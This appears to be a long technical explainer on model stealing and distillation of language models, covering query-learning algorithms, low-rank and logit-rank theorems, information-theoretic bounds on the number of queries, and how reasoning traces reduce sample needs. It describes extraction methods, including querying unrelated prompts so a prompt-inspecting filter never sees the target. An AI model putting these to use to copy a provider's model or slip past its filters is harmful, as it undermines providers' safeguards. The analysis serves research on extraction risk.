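The table contains three different rows, so the automaton has at least three states. The row for 111 matches the row for the empty string, which suggests that 111 leads back to the starting state. To find out where a symbol leads from a given state, the student appends it to a string that reaches that state and looks for a matching row. Two different states can have identical rows until the table includes a column that distinguishes them. L* therefore also lets the student submit a guess at the automaton. If the guess is wrong, the student receives a string on which it fails and uses that string to extend the table. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the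 number of states and the length of these strings.

A language model returns random text, so a single answer doesn't fill a cell in L*'s table. In *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, Liu and Moitra (2024) credit Kakade, Krishnamurthy, Mahajan and Zhang with extending the problem to such teachers. To generalize L* and get around the hardness of noisy parity, Kakade et al. introduced the conditional query, in which the student supplies the start of a text and receives one random continuation. Their algorithm uses a polynomial number of conditional queries, but it works only if the teacher has a property they call fidelity, which is unrelated to the fidelity of a copy. Not every teacher has this property, and Liu and Moitra showed that the student can succeed without it.

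### The rank of a text distribution

Suppose every text has T tokens from an alphabet of O tokens. For each length t, define a matrix with a row for every beginning of t tokens and a column for every possible continuation. Each entry is the probability that the teacher gives that continuation after that beginning. The teacher has rank S if every one of these matrices has rank at most S. A student can then express any row as a weighted sum of at most S others.

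For example, suppose a machine picks one of two coins at random, tosses it T times and writes down the results. Coin A lands heads 90% of the time and coin B 10%. The first ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences, but each sequence changes the probabilities of the later tosses only by changing the probability that the machine picked coin A. Every row is therefore a mixture of the row for coin A and the row for coin B, so the rank is 2.

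The same argument covers hidden Markov models, which move at random between S hidden states and emit a token in each. The beginning of a text affects the probabilities of what follows only through the probability of each hidden state, so the rank is at most S. A noisy parity also has rank 2, because what follows depends only on whether the count so far is odd or even.

Liu and Moitra prove that any teacher of rank S can be copied using a number of conditional queries polynomial in S, O, T and 1/η. With probability at least 1 − η, the copy is within total variation distance η of the teacher. This distance is again half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, taken over complete texts. The running time is also polynomial, and the copy can generate any amount of text without further queries. A pseudorandom function must have an enormous rank, since otherwise this theorem would give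 an efficient way to learn it.

### Spanning sets and the change of basis

The student first estimates next-token probabilities by sending the teacher the same beginning many times and counting how often each token comes next. It multiplies the probabilities of successive tokens to get the probability of a longer continuation. It estimates the next-token probabilities only once for each beginning and reuses them, so that all its estimates belong to one consistent distribution close to the teacher's.

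For each length, the student then looks for a spanning set, at most S beginnings whose rows it can combine to produce the others. Large weights in these combinations would magnify the errors in its estimates. Replacing a chosen row with a row it helps to produce multiplies the volume that the chosen rows enclose by the size of the replaced row's weight. If the volume were already as large as possible, no weight would therefore be larger than 1. The algorithm makes such replacements only until no weight exceeds 2, so each one at least doubles the volume and the search ends quickly.

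There are too many beginnings and continuations to list, so the student samples both at random. A spanning set for a large enough sample of beginnings also works for most of the beginnings that the teacher would write. The student records each row only at the sampled continuations and divides each entry by the probability of drawing that continuation. The shortened rows approximately preserve the distances between combinations of the full rows.

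To generate text, the copy tracks the weights that express the current beginning in terms of the spanning set. In the coin example, HH and TT are a spanning set for two tosses, and HHH and TTT for three. Suppose the copy has written HT. Both coins are equally likely to produce HT, so its row is half the row for HH plus half the row for TT. The next toss is heads with probability 0.89 after HH and 0.11 after TT, so the copy writes H next with probability 0.5.

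If it writes H, the weight of HH rises to 0.5 × 0.89 / 0.5 = 0.89 because HH was the better predictor, and the weight of TT falls to 0.11. The row for HTH is therefore 0.89 times the row for HHH plus 0.11 times the row for TTH. TTH is not in the next spanning set, but its row is about 0.1 times the row for HHH plus 0.9 times the row for TTT. Substituting this gives weights of about 0.90 for HHH and 0.10 for TTT, which the copy uses for the next token.

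This substitution is the change of basis. The student only needs to know how to express each member of a spanning set, extended by one token, in terms of the next set's members. Each position has at most S·O such extensions, even though the number of possible beginnings grows exponentially with length.

### Why the errors grow

In the coin example, all the weights are positive and add up to 1. In general they can be negative and as large as 2, so each change of basis can multiply the small errors in the student's estimates. If the errors doubled at every token, they would be about a billion times larger after 30 tokens.

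For most beginnings, the true row can be written with small weights, so the student could try to correct its estimate by moving it to the nearest combination with small weights. If "nearest" refers to total variation distance, this correction can double the error at each token. Suppose the estimate w is 0.01 from the true row z. The nearest combination with small weights is at most 0.01 from w, but it may lie in the wrong direction and be 0.02 from z.

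Liu and Moitra avoid this by using relative entropy, also called KL divergence, to measure the error:

KL(z‖w) = Σ_i z_i · ln(z_i / w_i)

Let z* be the allowed combination for which KL(z*‖w) is smallest. Because the allowed combinations form a convex set, which contains every mixture of its members, every allowed z satisfies

KL(z‖z*) ≤ KL(z‖w)

The correction never moves the estimate farther from any allowed combination, so it works without identifying which one is the true row. Each token now adds a small amount to the error instead of multiplying it. The student can keep the total error below any chosen limit by making its original estimates more precise, which takes polynomially many queries. The copy has to solve an optimization problem for each token it generates, but this takes only computing time, not more queries.

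### Real language models do not have low rank

The theorem would be useful for a real language model only if the model's rank were small. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) report in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* that the rank is not small. If you sample a moderate number of beginnings from a modern model, their likely continuations hardly overlap, so no beginning's row is close to a combination of the others.

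There are 10,000 prompts that ask the model to repeat a four-digit number, each with a different correct continuation. If the model gets each one right more than half the time, the entry for the correct number is larger than all the others in its row combined. Such a matrix has full rank, so the model's rank is at least 10,000. The same accuracy on ten-digit numbers implies a rank of at least 10 billion.

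The logits for the same task have a rank of at most 100, while the probabilities have a rank of 10 billion. The logit of the next digit only has to be high if that digit is the correct one at its position. A student can therefore describe the prompt by 100 numbers, one for each combination of position and digit, and each logit is a linear function of them.

*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) studies a matrix of logits with a row for each beginning h and a column for each pair of a continuation f and a next token z. Each entry is the logit of z after h followed by f, minus the average logit at that point. The attack on the output layer of commercial models relied on the low rank of the logits for a single next token. This larger matrix also has low rank, but that does not follow from the single-token case and had to be measured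 separately.

The researchers used up to 10,000 beginnings and as many continuations, with 50 likely next tokens for each continuation. On OLMo-7b, an open model with 7 billion parameters, they replaced the logits with approximations of rank 5 to 500 and measured the relative entropy between the model's predictions and the approximate ones. The error fell along a power law as the rank rose. The curve was nearly the same for matrices with up to 16 times fewer entries, so the pattern probably doesn't depend on sample size. The pattern was absent at the start of training and appeared early in pre-training. Other models gave similar results.

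They also used the pattern to generate text. They wrote the row for a target prompt as a combination of rows for unrelated prompts, some of them strings of random tokens. They then queried the model only on the unrelated prompts and combined the logits with the same weights. This produced a coherent continuation of the target prompt, with probabilities closer to the model's own than those of earlier training checkpoints. A filter that inspects prompts would receive only the unrelated ones.

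The rank needed depends on how much error is acceptable in a student. In the later paper, Golowich and colleagues measured the average absolute error in the logits of OLMo2-1b, a smaller model, using 4,000 beginnings and 4,000 continuations. The error fell roughly as d^−0.1, where d is the rank of the approximation. At that rate, halving the error requires a rank 1,024 times as high.

### A learning guarantee from logits

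A model with logit rank d is equivalent to a simple text generator that has a hidden state of d numbers, computes the logits as a linear function of this state, and multiplies the state by a different matrix for each token it writes. Even with d = 2, such generators can produce noisy parities, so probably no efficient method can learn all of these generators from random samples. Golowich and colleagues therefore let the student make logit queries, where it submits any text and receives the exact log-probability of every possible next token.

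The student again needs a spanning set for each position, but the other two tools from the low-rank case no longer work. Sampled continuations can miss rare tokens that become important once the student combines logits. Suppose there are only two tokens, with logits of 40 and 0 after one prompt and 40 and 20 after another. Samples from both prompts would almost certainly contain only the first token. But a combination could divide all the logits by 40, which would give the second token a probability of 27% after the first prompt and 38% after the second. The correction by relative entropy also fails, because converting the combined logits into probabilities makes it a non-convex problem with no known efficient solution.

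The new algorithm finds the continuations it needs by trial and error. The student starts with very few, builds a copy, and compares the copy's logits with the teacher's on newly sampled texts. If they disagree, the student adds the continuation that revealed the error and rebuilds the copy. Each added continuation depends on a direction in the d-dimensional space that the earlier ones hardly covered. The student can therefore add only about d continuations for each position, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the process ends.

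To keep the weights small, the student solves a single linear program at each token for the weights at all positions so far, instead of correcting them one token at a time. The program limits the size of each weight to 2, so a small error at an early position can't push the later weights out of range.

The theorem says that the copy comes within total variation distance ε of the teacher after a number of logit queries on the order of

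T^13 · d^4 · O^4 / ε^4

where O is again the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and the formula omits logarithmic factors. The teacher's logit rank may be approximate, but the theorem tolerates very little error. Even if T and O are ignored, the average error of the rank-d approximation must be below d^−9.5. At d = 1,000 that is about 3 × 10^−29, while the measured rate of d^−0.1 gives about 0.5. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge this gap and ask whether a better algorithm could close it. As it stands, the theorem does not cover the models whose logits they measured.

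A simplified version of the algorithm learned to partly imitate a real model, TinyStories-8M, which has 8 million parameters and writes simple children's stories. With a rank of 4,000, the copy produced text that was readable but clearly worse than fluent English, such as "there was a big house, where a family lived in the house" and "One day was a little girl".

### Replacing logits with samples

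Most rivals don't receive a complete list of logits, so they have to estimate next-token probabilities from repeated samples. Estimating a single probability near 0.5 with a standard error of 0.01 takes 0.25 / 0.0001 = 2,500 samples.

Rare tokens require many more samples. The student must sample a token around 100 times to estimate its logit to within about 0.1, which takes 100 million samples if the token has a probability of one in a million. A single logit query returns the exact logits of all tokens.

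Golowich and colleagues calculate the price of replacing a whole logit query. If no logit differs from the average by more than λ, and the student wants each one to within ε, it needs on the order of

e^(2λ) · O / ε²

samples, times a logarithmic factor. With λ = 10, a vocabulary of 100,000 and ε = 0.1, this is about 5 × 10^15 samples for a single text. The cost rises exponentially with λ because a token far below the average almost never appears.

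The student needs considerably fewer queries if the service lets customers choose the temperature. The temperature divides all the logits, so a temperature of 10 reduces λ in the example from 10 to 1. The student then has to multiply its estimates by 10, so they must be ten times as precise, but the query count still falls to about 7 × 10^9. Control over individual logits reveals even more, as the attack on the output layer showed.

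The formula applies to one way of using samples, and there may be better ones. Golowich and colleagues leave open whether any method can learn a model of low logit rank from conditional queries alone in polynomial time, without the exponential dependence on λ. They point out that an extremely accurate method would also settle an open question about learning certain Boolean functions from chosen inputs. For now, the result that needs only sampled text assumes that the model's probabilities have low rank. Low logit rank is a more realistic assumption, but the result based on it requires access to logits.

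### How large the bounds are

"Polynomial" only describes how a bound grows. Liu and Moitra don't state the exponents in their theorem, so the bound can't be converted into a number of queries. If S = 1,000, O = 100,000 and T = 1,000, the product S·O·T alone is 10^11, about 660 times the 151 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. The actual polynomial is probably much larger, as the individual steps of the proofs show. The table uses the same values, with d = 1,000 and an error of 0.1, and leaves out constants and logarithms.

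| Quantity | Formula | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Bare product | S·O·T | 10^11 |
| Conditional queries to estimate the next-token probabilities after one beginning | O·(T/0.1)² | 10^13 |
| Beginnings to sample for one spanning set, in Liu and Moitra | (S/0.1)^10 | 10^40 |
| The same step, in Golowich and colleagues | (S/0.1)² | 10^8 |
| Logit queries if the logit rank is exactly d | T^13·d^4·O/0.1^4 | 10^60 |
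| Logit queries if the logit rank is approximately d | T^13·d^4·O^4/0.1^4 | 10^75 |

The figure of 10^13 comes from the standard number of queries needed to estimate a distribution over O outcomes. Errors at individual tokens add up over the text, so the proof limits the error in each next-token distribution to 0.1/T, or 0.0001. Most next-token distributions put nearly all their probability on a few tokens, and a student could estimate these distributions with fewer queries.

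A rank of 1,000 is also far too low for a modern language model, since a model that can repeat four-digit numbers already has a higher rank. For a model that can repeat ten-digit numbers, the bare product is at least 10^18.

None of these upper bounds protects a provider, since a better method may need far fewer queries. For example, the two rows on spanning sets cover the same step in two proofs, and a more careful calculation reduced the number of samples from 10^40 to about 10^8 without any change to the teacher or the queries.

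The theorems also assume that the student starts with only the rank and must use queries to learn everything else, including that English sentences contain verbs. They don't show how many queries a pretrained student needs.

### Closeness in distribution and hard tasks

If a copy is within total variation distance η of the teacher, the probabilities that the two models assign to any set of texts differ by at most η. So when both models generate text from an empty prompt, their success rates on any test of that text, such as whether it contains a correct proof, also differ by at most η.

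The guarantee is much weaker for particular prompts. The guarantee bounds the distance over texts the teacher would write on its own, so a prompt counts only in proportion to the probability that the teacher would write it. If hard problems and their solutions make up 1% of the teacher's texts, a copy can get every solution wrong and still be within a distance of 0.01.

A small enough η also limits the copy's error on hard problems. If these make up a share q of the teacher's texts, the average distance between the two models' answers to them is at most 2η/q. When q is 1%, η must be 0.0005 to bring this limit down to 0.1. If the teacher solves 80% of the hard problems, the copy then solves at least 70%. The bound for logit queries grows as 1/ε^4, so reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.0005 multiplies the number of queries in the bound by 1.6 billion. A rival interested only in hard problems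 would avoid this increase by sending the teacher hard problems and measuring the copy's success on those.

A student can also have the teacher's abilities without being close to the teacher, since correct solutions can differ in wording. Even if getting within a distance of 0.99 of the teacher provably took at least a trillion queries, a student that used fewer might still solve every problem the teacher solves.

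## How much one sampled answer can tell the student

An answer of 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 131,072 (2^17) can take 2^34,000 different values. The counting bound for labels therefore also applies to text, but each query counts as up to 34,000 yes-or-no labels. A student learns far less than that about the teacher from one answer, because it could have predicted much of the text and part of the rest comes from random sampling.

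Let θ stand for the teacher, x for the prompt and Y for the answer. The information that the answer carries about the teacher is

I = H(Y | x) − H(Y | x, θ)

The entropy H measures uncertainty in bits. It is the average of log₂(1/p) over the possible answers, where p is the probability of each answer. H(Y | x) is the student's uncertainty about the answer before it arrives. H(Y | x, θ) is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew all the teacher's probabilities, and it comes entirely from the random draw of the tokens.

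Suppose the student considers two teachers equally likely. One answers yes to a certain prompt 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. Yes and no are then equally likely overall, so the answer has one bit of entropy. If the student knew which teacher it had, the answer would still have 0.47 bits of entropy. The answer therefore carries 0.53 bits of information about which teacher it is, as much as a label with 10% noise. If the student asks for a random ten-digit number, the answer has 33 bits of entropy, but it carries no information about the teacher if every possible teacher picks the number uniformly at random.

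We can put an upper limit on the information one answer gives about the teacher without listing every teacher the student considers possible. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) shows that this information is at most the average relative entropy between the possible teachers and any fixed reference distribution, such as the student's own predictions. With that reference, the relative entropy for one teacher is the average number of bits the student needs to encode the teacher's answer, minus the number the teacher needs. This difference is small when the student already predicts the teacher well. If the student needs 0.6 bits per token and the teacher 0.5, the difference for a 2,000-token answer is 200 bits.

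### From bits to a minimum number of queries

Fano's inequality turns this measure into a lower bound on the number of queries. Suppose there are M equally likely teachers, and the student has to name the right one with error probability at most δ.

1. Before the first query, the student's uncertainty is log₂ M bits.
2. After the student has made its guess, finding out whether the guess is right resolves at most one bit. If it is right, no uncertainty remains. If it is wrong, which happens with probability at most δ, at most log₂ M bits remain. The uncertainty after the guess is therefore at most 1 + δ·log₂ M.
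3. The student computes its guess from the answers, so the answers must have supplied the difference, at least (1 − δ)·log₂ M − 1 bits.
4. If no single answer can carry more than I bits, n answers carry at most n·I. This also holds when the student chooses each prompt in light of earlier answers, as long as I is the maximum over all prompts and over everything the student may already have learned.

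The number of queries must therefore satisfy

n ≥ ((1 − δ)·log₂ M − 1) / I

*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) gives a general bound of this form for language models, with the information per reply in the denominator. If the copy only has to be approximately right, Scarlett and Cevher divide M by the largest number of teachers that a single copy could approximate closely enough.

The factor 1 − δ makes the bound weaker than plain counting when the student is allowed to fail often. At δ = 0.5, it halves the number of queries the bound requires, whereas the counting bound falls by only one yes-or-no label. The factor is necessary because answers can be random. If a coin toss decides whether an answer reveals the teacher completely or not at all, the answer carries only (log₂ M)/2 bits on average, yet one query is enough to succeed half the time.

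### Sixteen million answers and a trillion weights

Anthropic traced over 16 million exchanges to three laboratories. If each answer had 2,000 tokens, the laboratories received 3.2 × 10^10 tokens. At the ceiling of 17 bits per token, this is about 5.4 × 10^11 bits. A teacher with a trillion weights of 16 bits each takes 1.6 × 10^13 bits to store, about 30 times as much. The answer length, vocabulary size and model size are assumptions, not measurements of a real campaign or model.

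With these figures, no method could recover a trillion arbitrary weights from 16 million answers. It would take at least 470 million, more than three times the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba. The ceiling of 17 bits overstates what the student can learn, because it assumes that every token is equally likely to the student and that the teacher adds no randomness of its own. Real text is much more predictable. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained a language model of only 2.2 million weights on Wikipedia articles. The model needed about 4.7 bits per token to encode new articles, although its vocabulary allows up to 11.

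This result only rules out recovering arbitrary weights, where every combination of bits is equally likely. Training produces weights with a great deal of structure, and the same behavior may have a much shorter description. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, constructed such descriptions through a form of distillation. Their method encodes a student's training instead of its weights:

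1. The sender and the receiver hold identical copies of the untrained student and use the same random number generator, so both can produce the same numbered list of texts from the student.
2. The sender also has a teacher. It selects a text from the list by a rule that makes the selected texts follow the teacher's probabilities, and it sends only the text's number.
3. Both sides train their copies of the student on this text. They then repeat the procedure with the updated student.

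If the student and teacher agree, the first text on the list can be used, and its number takes only a few bits. Otherwise, the number takes about as many bits as the relative entropy between the teacher and the student. The receiver can rebuild the trained student from these numbers without the teacher. The length of the description doesn't depend on how many weights the student has or how random the text is. For language models trained with the best balance between size and data, it was about one bit per weight. Among models with equal loss, larger ones had shorter descriptions.

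Other researchers have measured how much arbitrary data a network can store through training. Random data contains no patterns, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorizing it. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-type models store about 3.6 bits per weight this way. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits per weight, from models trained on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per weight for another family of small networks trained on random labels, so the figure depends on the network and the task.

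| Bits per weight | Basis | Total for a trillion weights | Answers at 34,000 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Stored precision | 1.6 × 10^13 | 470 million |
| 3.6 | Memorized random text | 3.6 × 10^12 | 106 million |
| 2 | Memorized invented facts | 2 × 10^12 | 59 million |
| 1 | Encoded training run | 10^12 | 29 million |
| 0.78 | Memorized random labels | 7.8 × 10^11 | 23 million |

Only the 470 million figure is a lower bound, and it holds only for arbitrary weights. The memorization figures measure how much a network can hold, not how much a particular teacher has learned from real text. The one-bit-per-weight figure is the length of one description, and a much shorter one may exist. All the totals are also extrapolated to a trillion weights from far smaller models. A provider therefore can't conclude from the table that 16 million answers are too few even for a close copy of its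 model's behavior.

### What the student still lacks

A rival that wants the teacher's abilities needs only the information its student is missing, since the student already has some of those abilities. Let k be the length in bits of the shortest program that gives the student the missing skill, where the program may use everything the student already knows.

One such program contains the teacher's answers in compressed form, together with the code that trains the student on them. If each answer takes I bits and the rest of the program takes c bits, the whole program has n·I + c bits. It can't be shorter than the shortest program, so

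n ≥ (k − c) / I

When c is small, this lower bound is about k/I. If we again assume values, with k at 10^7 bits (1.25 megabytes) and each answer carrying 2,000 bits (one bit per token), the student needs at least 5,000 answers. At 0.1 bits per token, the minimum would be 50,000. At 2,000 bits per answer, 16 million answers would be too few only if k were above 3.2 × 10^10 bits (4 gigabytes).

The term c includes the prompts, which can themselves contain a lot of information. A rival that sends the teacher a carefully chosen set of mathematics problems has put part of the required knowledge into the program before the teacher answers. The rival can also get information elsewhere, such as by running generated code to see whether it works. Either way, the teacher has to supply less information, and the lower bound falls.

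Computing power can also reduce k. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) discusses AlphaZero, which learned to play chess at a superhuman level from the rules alone. A program containing the rules and the training algorithm is short, but it takes thousands of hours to run on specialized chips. Without a time limit, k is therefore tiny for chess, and the bound requires almost no answers from a teacher. A student with less computing power would need a longer program that contains more of the finished strategy. The same may be true of any skill that a rival could develop through trial and error with automatic checking. For such a skill, the teacher's answers save the rival computation but supply little information it could not have produced itself.

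### Attempts to measure k

No algorithm can calculate k in general. Finding a program that works gives only an upper bound on k, since a shorter one might exist. But a lower bound on the number of answers requires a lower bound on k, which is much harder to get. Gregory Chaitin proved, as Finzi and colleagues describe, that any formal system has a limit above which it can't prove a lower bound on the description length of any particular string. This limit is often no more than a few thousand bits. A proof that some skill needs 10^7 bits is therefore out of reach if the program may run for any length of time. With a time limit, someone could in principle try every shorter program, but there are about 2^10,000,000 of them.

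In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) looked for short programs that adapt a pretrained model to a task. Some programs contained a prompt with examples. Others contained an adapter (a small set of additional weights) or training examples compressed with the model's help. One task was GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, of which the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% before adaptation. The last column of the table gives the length of each program divided by the assumed 2,000 bits per answer.

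| Student | Accuracy on GSM8K | Program length in bits | Equivalent in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3, 32 billion weights | 72.2% | 4,358 | 2.2 |
| Olmo3, 32 billion weights | 78.4% | 1.2 million | 600 |
| Olmo3, 7 billion weights | 67.6% (its maximum) | 5 million | 2,500 |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion weights | 58.4% (its maximum) | 50 billion | 25 million |

The last row does not show that some students need more than 16 million answers. Its 50 billion bits is about the size of all of SmolLM3's weights at 16 bits each, but the training set takes only about 30 million bits. A program that contained the training set and repeated the training exactly should reach the same accuracy with less than a thousandth of the length. That would reduce the equivalent from 25 million answers to about 15,000, and the true k could be smaller still.

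An even shorter description was enough to improve a student that was already good at the task. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised the GSM8K accuracy of a version of Qwen2.5 with about 7 billion weights from 76% to 91% by changing only 13 numbers, 208 bits in total. Part of this gain may come from the format of the answers, since the paper also lists 88.2% for the same model before this training under another test procedure. At 2,000 bits per answer, 208 bits are about a tenth of one answer.

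However, no method found these 13 numbers from a tenth of an answer. The training used reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts problems and receives a reward for each correct result. The student went through 7,500 problems three times, making four attempts at each problem per pass, or 90,000 attempts in total. A practical method can therefore need far more data to find a skill than the skill's shortest description contains.

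Distillation may need more answers than the bound requires, and the comparison with ordinary training on written solutions offers a possible reason. With the same 13 numbers, a student trained on solutions reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that a solution mixes useful steps with irrelevant details, such as the choice of words, and that the student can't distinguish them, so it uses part of its limited capacity on details that don't improve its accuracy. In reinforcement learning, each attempt yields at most one bit of reward, but that bit depends directly on whether the result is correct. The solutions in this test came from a data set, and the result may differ for answers written by another model.

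Tan and colleagues measured how much of the training data a student stores. They fine-tuned a model of 0.5 billion weights on 2,000 three-digit additions, and its accuracy rose from 77% to between 93.5% and 96%. The model stored only about 193 bits specific to those examples, roughly a tenth of a bit per example. The researchers also inserted random eight-digit numbers, each containing 26.4 bits, into the training data for another task. The student stored 4.5 bits of a number that appeared once and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times. A student can't work out an arbitrary number from what it already knows, so the training data has to supply every bit. These results suggest that k is larger for a body of unfamiliar facts than for a skill the student has almost mastered, although the experiment covered only one small model and very simple tasks.

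#### Measuring information from the loss curve

Prequential coding estimates how much a model has learned without searching for a short program. A sender encodes each batch of training text with the current model, then trains the model on that batch. As the model improves, later batches take fewer bits. The total includes bits that encode random details of the text, so researchers subtract the number of bits the final model would need for the same data. The remainder is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. If a student's loss falls steadily from 0.6 to 0.5 bits per token over 10 million tokens, this area is 500,000 bits.

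Finzi and colleagues point out that this estimate is not a proven bound in either direction. It could be too high or too low because the total length and the part they subtract from it are both upper bounds. In their comparisons, the prequential estimate was typically several times as large as the one from requential coding, the method based on numbered lists of texts. Requential coding gives an actual description of the trained student, but took 2 to 10 times as long to compute.

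Neither method has yet given a figure for the skills that a rival's student lacks. Finzi and colleagues mention the possibility of measuring what new data adds to a pretrained language model, but they did not pursue it. One could do this with requential coding by starting with a pretrained student and distilling a stronger teacher into it. The calculation requires the probabilities that both models assign to the same text. The provider has the teacher's and the rival has the student's, so neither can do it alone. A provider could substitute an openly available model for the rival's student, but would again get only an upper bound on k.

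## What written reasoning adds to the answer

How much a student can learn from one query also depends on whether the answer includes the teacher's reasoning trace. A parity function on four bits shows the difference. Suppose the teacher's secret subset consists of the first and third bits. The teacher reads the input from left to right and writes down a running total, which starts at 0 and switches between 0 and 1 whenever a bit in the subset is 1. The last total is the answer. For the input 1111, the teacher writes:

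| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Running total | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The total changes at positions 1 and 3, so this one trace reveals the subset. From the answer alone, 0, the student learns only that the subset has an even number of members. Eight of the 16 possible subsets fit, so the student needs three more answers to find the right one.

The trace also splits the student's problem into small parts. Each total depends only on the previous total and one bit, so the student can test each position separately, with two checks per position, or eight in all. Without the trace, a student that tries out subsets can't tell how close it is, because every wrong subset gives the right answer on exactly eight of the 16 inputs, even if it is wrong about only one position. With 1,000 bits, a student has 2,000 possibilities to check if it uses traces, compared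 with 2^1000 if it tries out whole subsets.

Gaussian elimination avoids this search and needs only slightly more than 1,000 random examples. Traces reduce that number to about 15. A trace settles every position where the input bit is 1, and after 15 examples there is a 97% chance that every position has had a 1 at least once. But a thousand one-bit answers are easy to collect, and the 15 traces contain 15,000 written totals. For parity without noise, the traces therefore mainly save computation, and only for a student that doesn't use linear algebra.

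Noise makes that saving much larger. Suppose the teacher keeps the correct total in memory but writes down the wrong value 10% of the time, independently at each step. A student who sees only the final answers to random inputs must solve the noisy parity problem, for which no efficient method is known. With traces, the student can take the examples in which a given bit is 1 and check whether the written total changed at that bit in most of them. A hundred random traces are enough to identify which of the 1,000 positions count toward the total, with probability above 99%.

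### How the number of examples depends on the length of the trace

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies this difference for general classes of teachers. The teacher is a next-token generator, a function that takes a text and returns one token. Starting from the prompt, it generates T tokens, appending each to the text before generating the next. The last token is the answer, and the generated tokens before it are the trace. The prompts are drawn at random from some distribution, and the student knows the class that contains the teacher.

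The problem has two versions, in which the student sees each prompt with either the teacher's final token alone or all T tokens. In both versions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the student must give the teacher's final token on all but a fraction ε of new prompts, but it does not have to reproduce the trace.

If the class contains M generators, Joshi and colleagues prove that

(2/ε) · (ln M + ln(1/δ))

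examples are enough, with or without traces. The student picks any generator that fits all the examples. A generator that gives a wrong answer on more than a share ε of prompts fits m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. For large enough m, it is therefore unlikely that any of the M candidates is both wrong and still in the running. The length T does not appear, because M generators can produce at most M different ways of turning prompts into final answers.

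For a teacher with a trillion weights of 16 bits each, ln M is about 1.1 × 10^13. The upper bound for an error of 0.1 is then 2.2 × 10^14 examples, over a million times the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. This bound assumes that the student starts with no knowledge of which weights are plausible.

Some classes are infinite or too large for this formula to be useful, so learning theorists often measure a class by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. Thresholds between 0 and 1 have a VC dimension of 1 because a single input can receive either label, but no threshold gives the smaller of two inputs a 1 and the larger a 0.

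For generators that write only zeros and ones and have VC dimension D, the number of examples that suffices is on the order of

- (T·D·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε with answers only
- (D·log T·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε with traces

With traces 10,000 tokens long, replacing T by log T reduces the main term by a factor of roughly 750, leaving out constants.

Traces help because the teacher uses the same function at every step. A trace of T tokens therefore gives the student T labeled examples of that function, one for each prefix of the text. A class of VC dimension D can label the N = mT prefixes from m traces in at most (eN/D)^D ways, and the logarithm of this number grows only as D·log N. The argument for a finite class then works with this number in place of M. If the teacher used a different function at each step, the student would have to learn T functions, and the number of examples needed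 would grow in proportion to T even with traces.

#### A secret string

Without traces, the factor T is sometimes unavoidable. Joshi and colleagues prove that for any D and T, there is a class of VC dimension D that requires at least DT/2 random examples. With fewer, whatever method the student uses, there is some teacher in the class for which the student's error is at least 1/4 with probability at least 0.8.

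In a simple class of this kind, each teacher has a secret string of 1,000 bits. When a student queries position i, the teacher writes out the whole string as its reasoning trace, then gives the i-th bit as its answer. A student that sees the trace learns the whole string from one query. If it sees only the answers, it has to query about 500 different positions and guess the rest to get three quarters of the bits right.

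If the teacher writes zeros after any beginning that doesn't match its string, the student can see a 1 only by giving it a beginning that does match. The class then has a VC dimension of only 1, because no pair of beginnings can receive all four combinations of next bits.

Answers are nearly as good as traces in classes where another measure, the Littlestone dimension L, is small. In these classes, the trace length matters little even if the student sees only answers. L is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best learner when the learner must predict each label before seeing it. For the secret strings, L is 1,000 because the opponent can declare every guess wrong.

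| What limits the class | Examples with answers only | Examples with traces |
|---|---|---|
| M generators | log M | log M |
| VC dimension D | T·D | D·log T |
| Littlestone dimension L | L·log T | L·log T |

The table leaves out ε, δ and constants. Joshi and colleagues show that, for each entry, some class needs that many examples, except possibly for the factors of log T. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) and *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) further study how the number of examples depends on T. Traces can't make the problem easier than learning to predict a single token, since that is the case T = 1.

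The two versions differ more clearly in computation. If a student can efficiently find a generator that fits a set of next-token examples, it can also learn from traces in time polynomial in T, the prompt length and the size of the generator. A student that sees only answers has no such guarantee, because it has to find a generator whose unseen steps lead to the right answers.

These theorems describe a simpler situation than distillation. They assume that the teacher always gives the same output for the same prompt, every trace has the same length, and the answer is one token. The lower bound also assumes random prompts, although choosing the prompts barely helps in the secret-string example because each answer still reveals only one bit.

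### When a trace separates similar teachers

Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, noticed that the bounds of Joshi and colleagues still grow as 1/ε even when the student learns from traces. Joshi and colleagues require the student to get the whole trace right on all but a share ε of prompts, which guarantees that its answers are right at least as often. Their bounds don't account for the possibility that a student that gets few answers wrong gets many traces wrong.

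To measure that possibility, Altabaa and colleagues treat every candidate h as a function that returns both an answer and a trace. For two candidates, they define

I(h₁, h₂) = −ln P(h₁ and h₂ give the same answer and the same trace)

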